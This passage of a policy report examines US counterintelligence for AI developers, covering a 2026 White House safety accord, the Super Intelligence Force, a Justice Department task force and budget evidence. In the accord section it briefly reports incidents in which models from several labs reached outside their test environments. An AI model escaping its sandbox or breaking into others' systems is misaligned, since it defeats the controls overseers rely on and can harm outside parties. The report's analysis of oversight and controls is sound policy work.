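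The Megaspeed case would have suited a joint team well, because officials suspected both smuggling and spying. It isn't publicly known whether the strike force worked on it. A joint team might have brought prosecutors in earlier, but it would not necessarily have warned Nvidia, since prosecutors would still have been investigating one of the company's customers.

The government does not appear to have published a count of technology-theft charges for 2025 and 2026 compiled in the same way as the earlier count of 25. Such a count would show whether prosecutions have fallen.

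### An accord about what models might do

The accord of September 29, 2026 deals with a different danger. It asks companies that train the most advanced models to set up four layers of controls, as Mascellino describes them:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks those controls
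- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

None of the four is aimed at foreign spies. The accord followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside their test environments. Its rule on hacking is therefore meant to stop a company's own model from breaking into other people's systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalizing self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the option of making the measures law later.

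Some of the controls could still help against spies. A system that records everything a model does may also record an employee copying its weights. An independent board committee would give the FBI somewhere to take a warning about a chief executive. Not having that was one of the difficulties at Nvidia. Jensen Huang signed the accord for Nvidia a month before the Times reported on his relationship with Alice Huang.

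The accord may also create a new weakness. Outside auditors need access to unreleased models and to the systems that guard them, and one auditor may work for several competing developers. A foreign intelligence service that recruited such an auditor could learn about all of those developers at once. Companies could reduce this risk by having auditors work on company premises, on machines that cannot copy files out.

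The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for AI safety. They could use those meetings to share information about foreign recruiters, but the accord is not legally binding, so it cannot extend the antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. He tasked it with coordinating federal efforts so that the United States "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He also wanted it to protect the interests of all Americans. Protecting AI developers from espionage would serve either goal, but his description of the force's task does not mention it.

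The force has four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Jay Clayton leads it and is also Director of National Intelligence, so he reads the agencies' classified reports on foreign spying and deals with the companies being targeted. No earlier coordinator of AI policy had both roles. He could ask each agency which AI companies it has warned, and tell NCSC to contact the rest.

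It is unclear whether Clayton will do so. A body that has to coordinate all the government's work on AI has many other demands on its time, and companies will want to talk to him about rules and contracts. Counterintelligence could easily come last on the agenda, particularly because most of it can't be discussed with people who lack clearances.

### The Justice Department's task force

On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche had set out the plan in an internal memo dated October 13. The task force will set priorities for AI prosecutions, write rules for them and act as the department's main link to Clayton's force. It will also absorb a unit created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The department did not disclose the task force's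 staff or budget.

The task force's stated concern is that foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters will misuse AI, so it does not appear to replace the strike force, although its purpose also includes dealing with foreign governments. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely follows the department's news release, also gives the broader aim of safeguarding "critical super intelligence technologies". A prosecutor could read that to include stopping the theft of model weights. However, the examples all concern what people do with AI, and the description does not mention espionage or trade secrets.

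The task force's leaders also have different jobs from those who ran the strike force. Olsen headed the National Security Division, which handles espionage cases. The task force's co-leaders are Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, who mainly oversees the department's civil work, and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. The announcement did not give the Commerce Department a leadership role. The National Security Division can still prosecute spies without the task force.

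The task force's first major product is guidance that treats AI companies as possible offenders. The Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance on December 3. It explains how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programs, an assessment they use when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. Weiss urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. The announcement does not mention protecting companies from foreign spies.

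This could make developers slower to ask for help. A company that reports a stolen password to the FBI may have to explain why its controls failed, and the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, might later examine those controls in a case about the company's own conduct. The department could ease this worry by promising not to use a prompt report of espionage against the company that made it, unless the company had lied.

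| Body or agreement | Began | Stated task | Does it cover spying on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive Technology Strike Force | February 2023 | Keep advanced technology from hostile governments | Partly, through cases of theft and illegal export |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight for advanced models | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4, 2026 | Coordinate federal work on AI | Not explicitly |
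| Justice Department task force | November 5, 2026 | Prosecute misuse of AI and safeguard the technology | Not explicitly |

### Has counterintelligence fallen behind?

H.R. McMaster, who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 with Frank Cilluffo and Ben Buchanan, blamed the lag in counterintelligence on the shift to counterterrorism. Published figures support parts of this claim but are too incomplete to measure the lag.

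The best budget evidence for McMaster's explanation is the secret intelligence budget for fiscal 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked. Of the $52.6 billion total, the agencies planned to spend $17.2 billion on fighting terrorism, about four and a half times the $3.8 billion planned for counterintelligence. Priorities have changed since then. The government requested $81.9 billion for the national intelligence program for fiscal 2026, but it does not publish the share for counterintelligence. The FBI's public budget combines counterterrorism and counterintelligence, so it does not show any shift from one to the other.

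The FBI has also lost some capacity, or at least shifted some of its attention elsewhere. The administration proposed cutting the bureau's budget by about $545 million for fiscal 2026. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement. Some of them may have come from counterintelligence squads, but the totals don't show how many. ODNI's staff cuts suggest a similar loss of capacity, though it is also unclear how much they affected NCSC.

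Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2020 that the bureau had nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases, that almost half were related to China, and that it was opening a new one about every ten hours. The strike force's 25 prosecutions in nearly two years are far fewer, but comparing them with the FBI's caseload is unfair because counterintelligence agents often want to watch a spy, mislead him or warn his target, none of which produces a criminal charge.

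Wray's numbers measure the FBI's workload and don't show how much spying it missed. More cases could mean more spies or more FBI agents looking for them. Officials also tend to quote such figures when they want more money, as Wray did in 2023, when he told a House budget panel that China's hackers outnumbered the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one.

The DCSA figures have a similar problem because they leave out most of what AI developers do. Incidents identified at cleared contractors rose by only about 7% in the latest report. The near doubling of suspected honey traps at Google is one person's estimate.

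McMaster's claim is therefore plausible, and it fits the known cases at Google and OpenAI, where the companies found the problems before the government did. Congress could make the claim easier to test by requiring a short annual report, without company names, on how many AI companies agencies had warned, the median time the warnings took, and how many technology-theft cases were charged. DCSA already publishes figures on suspicious contacts without revealing which contractors reported them.
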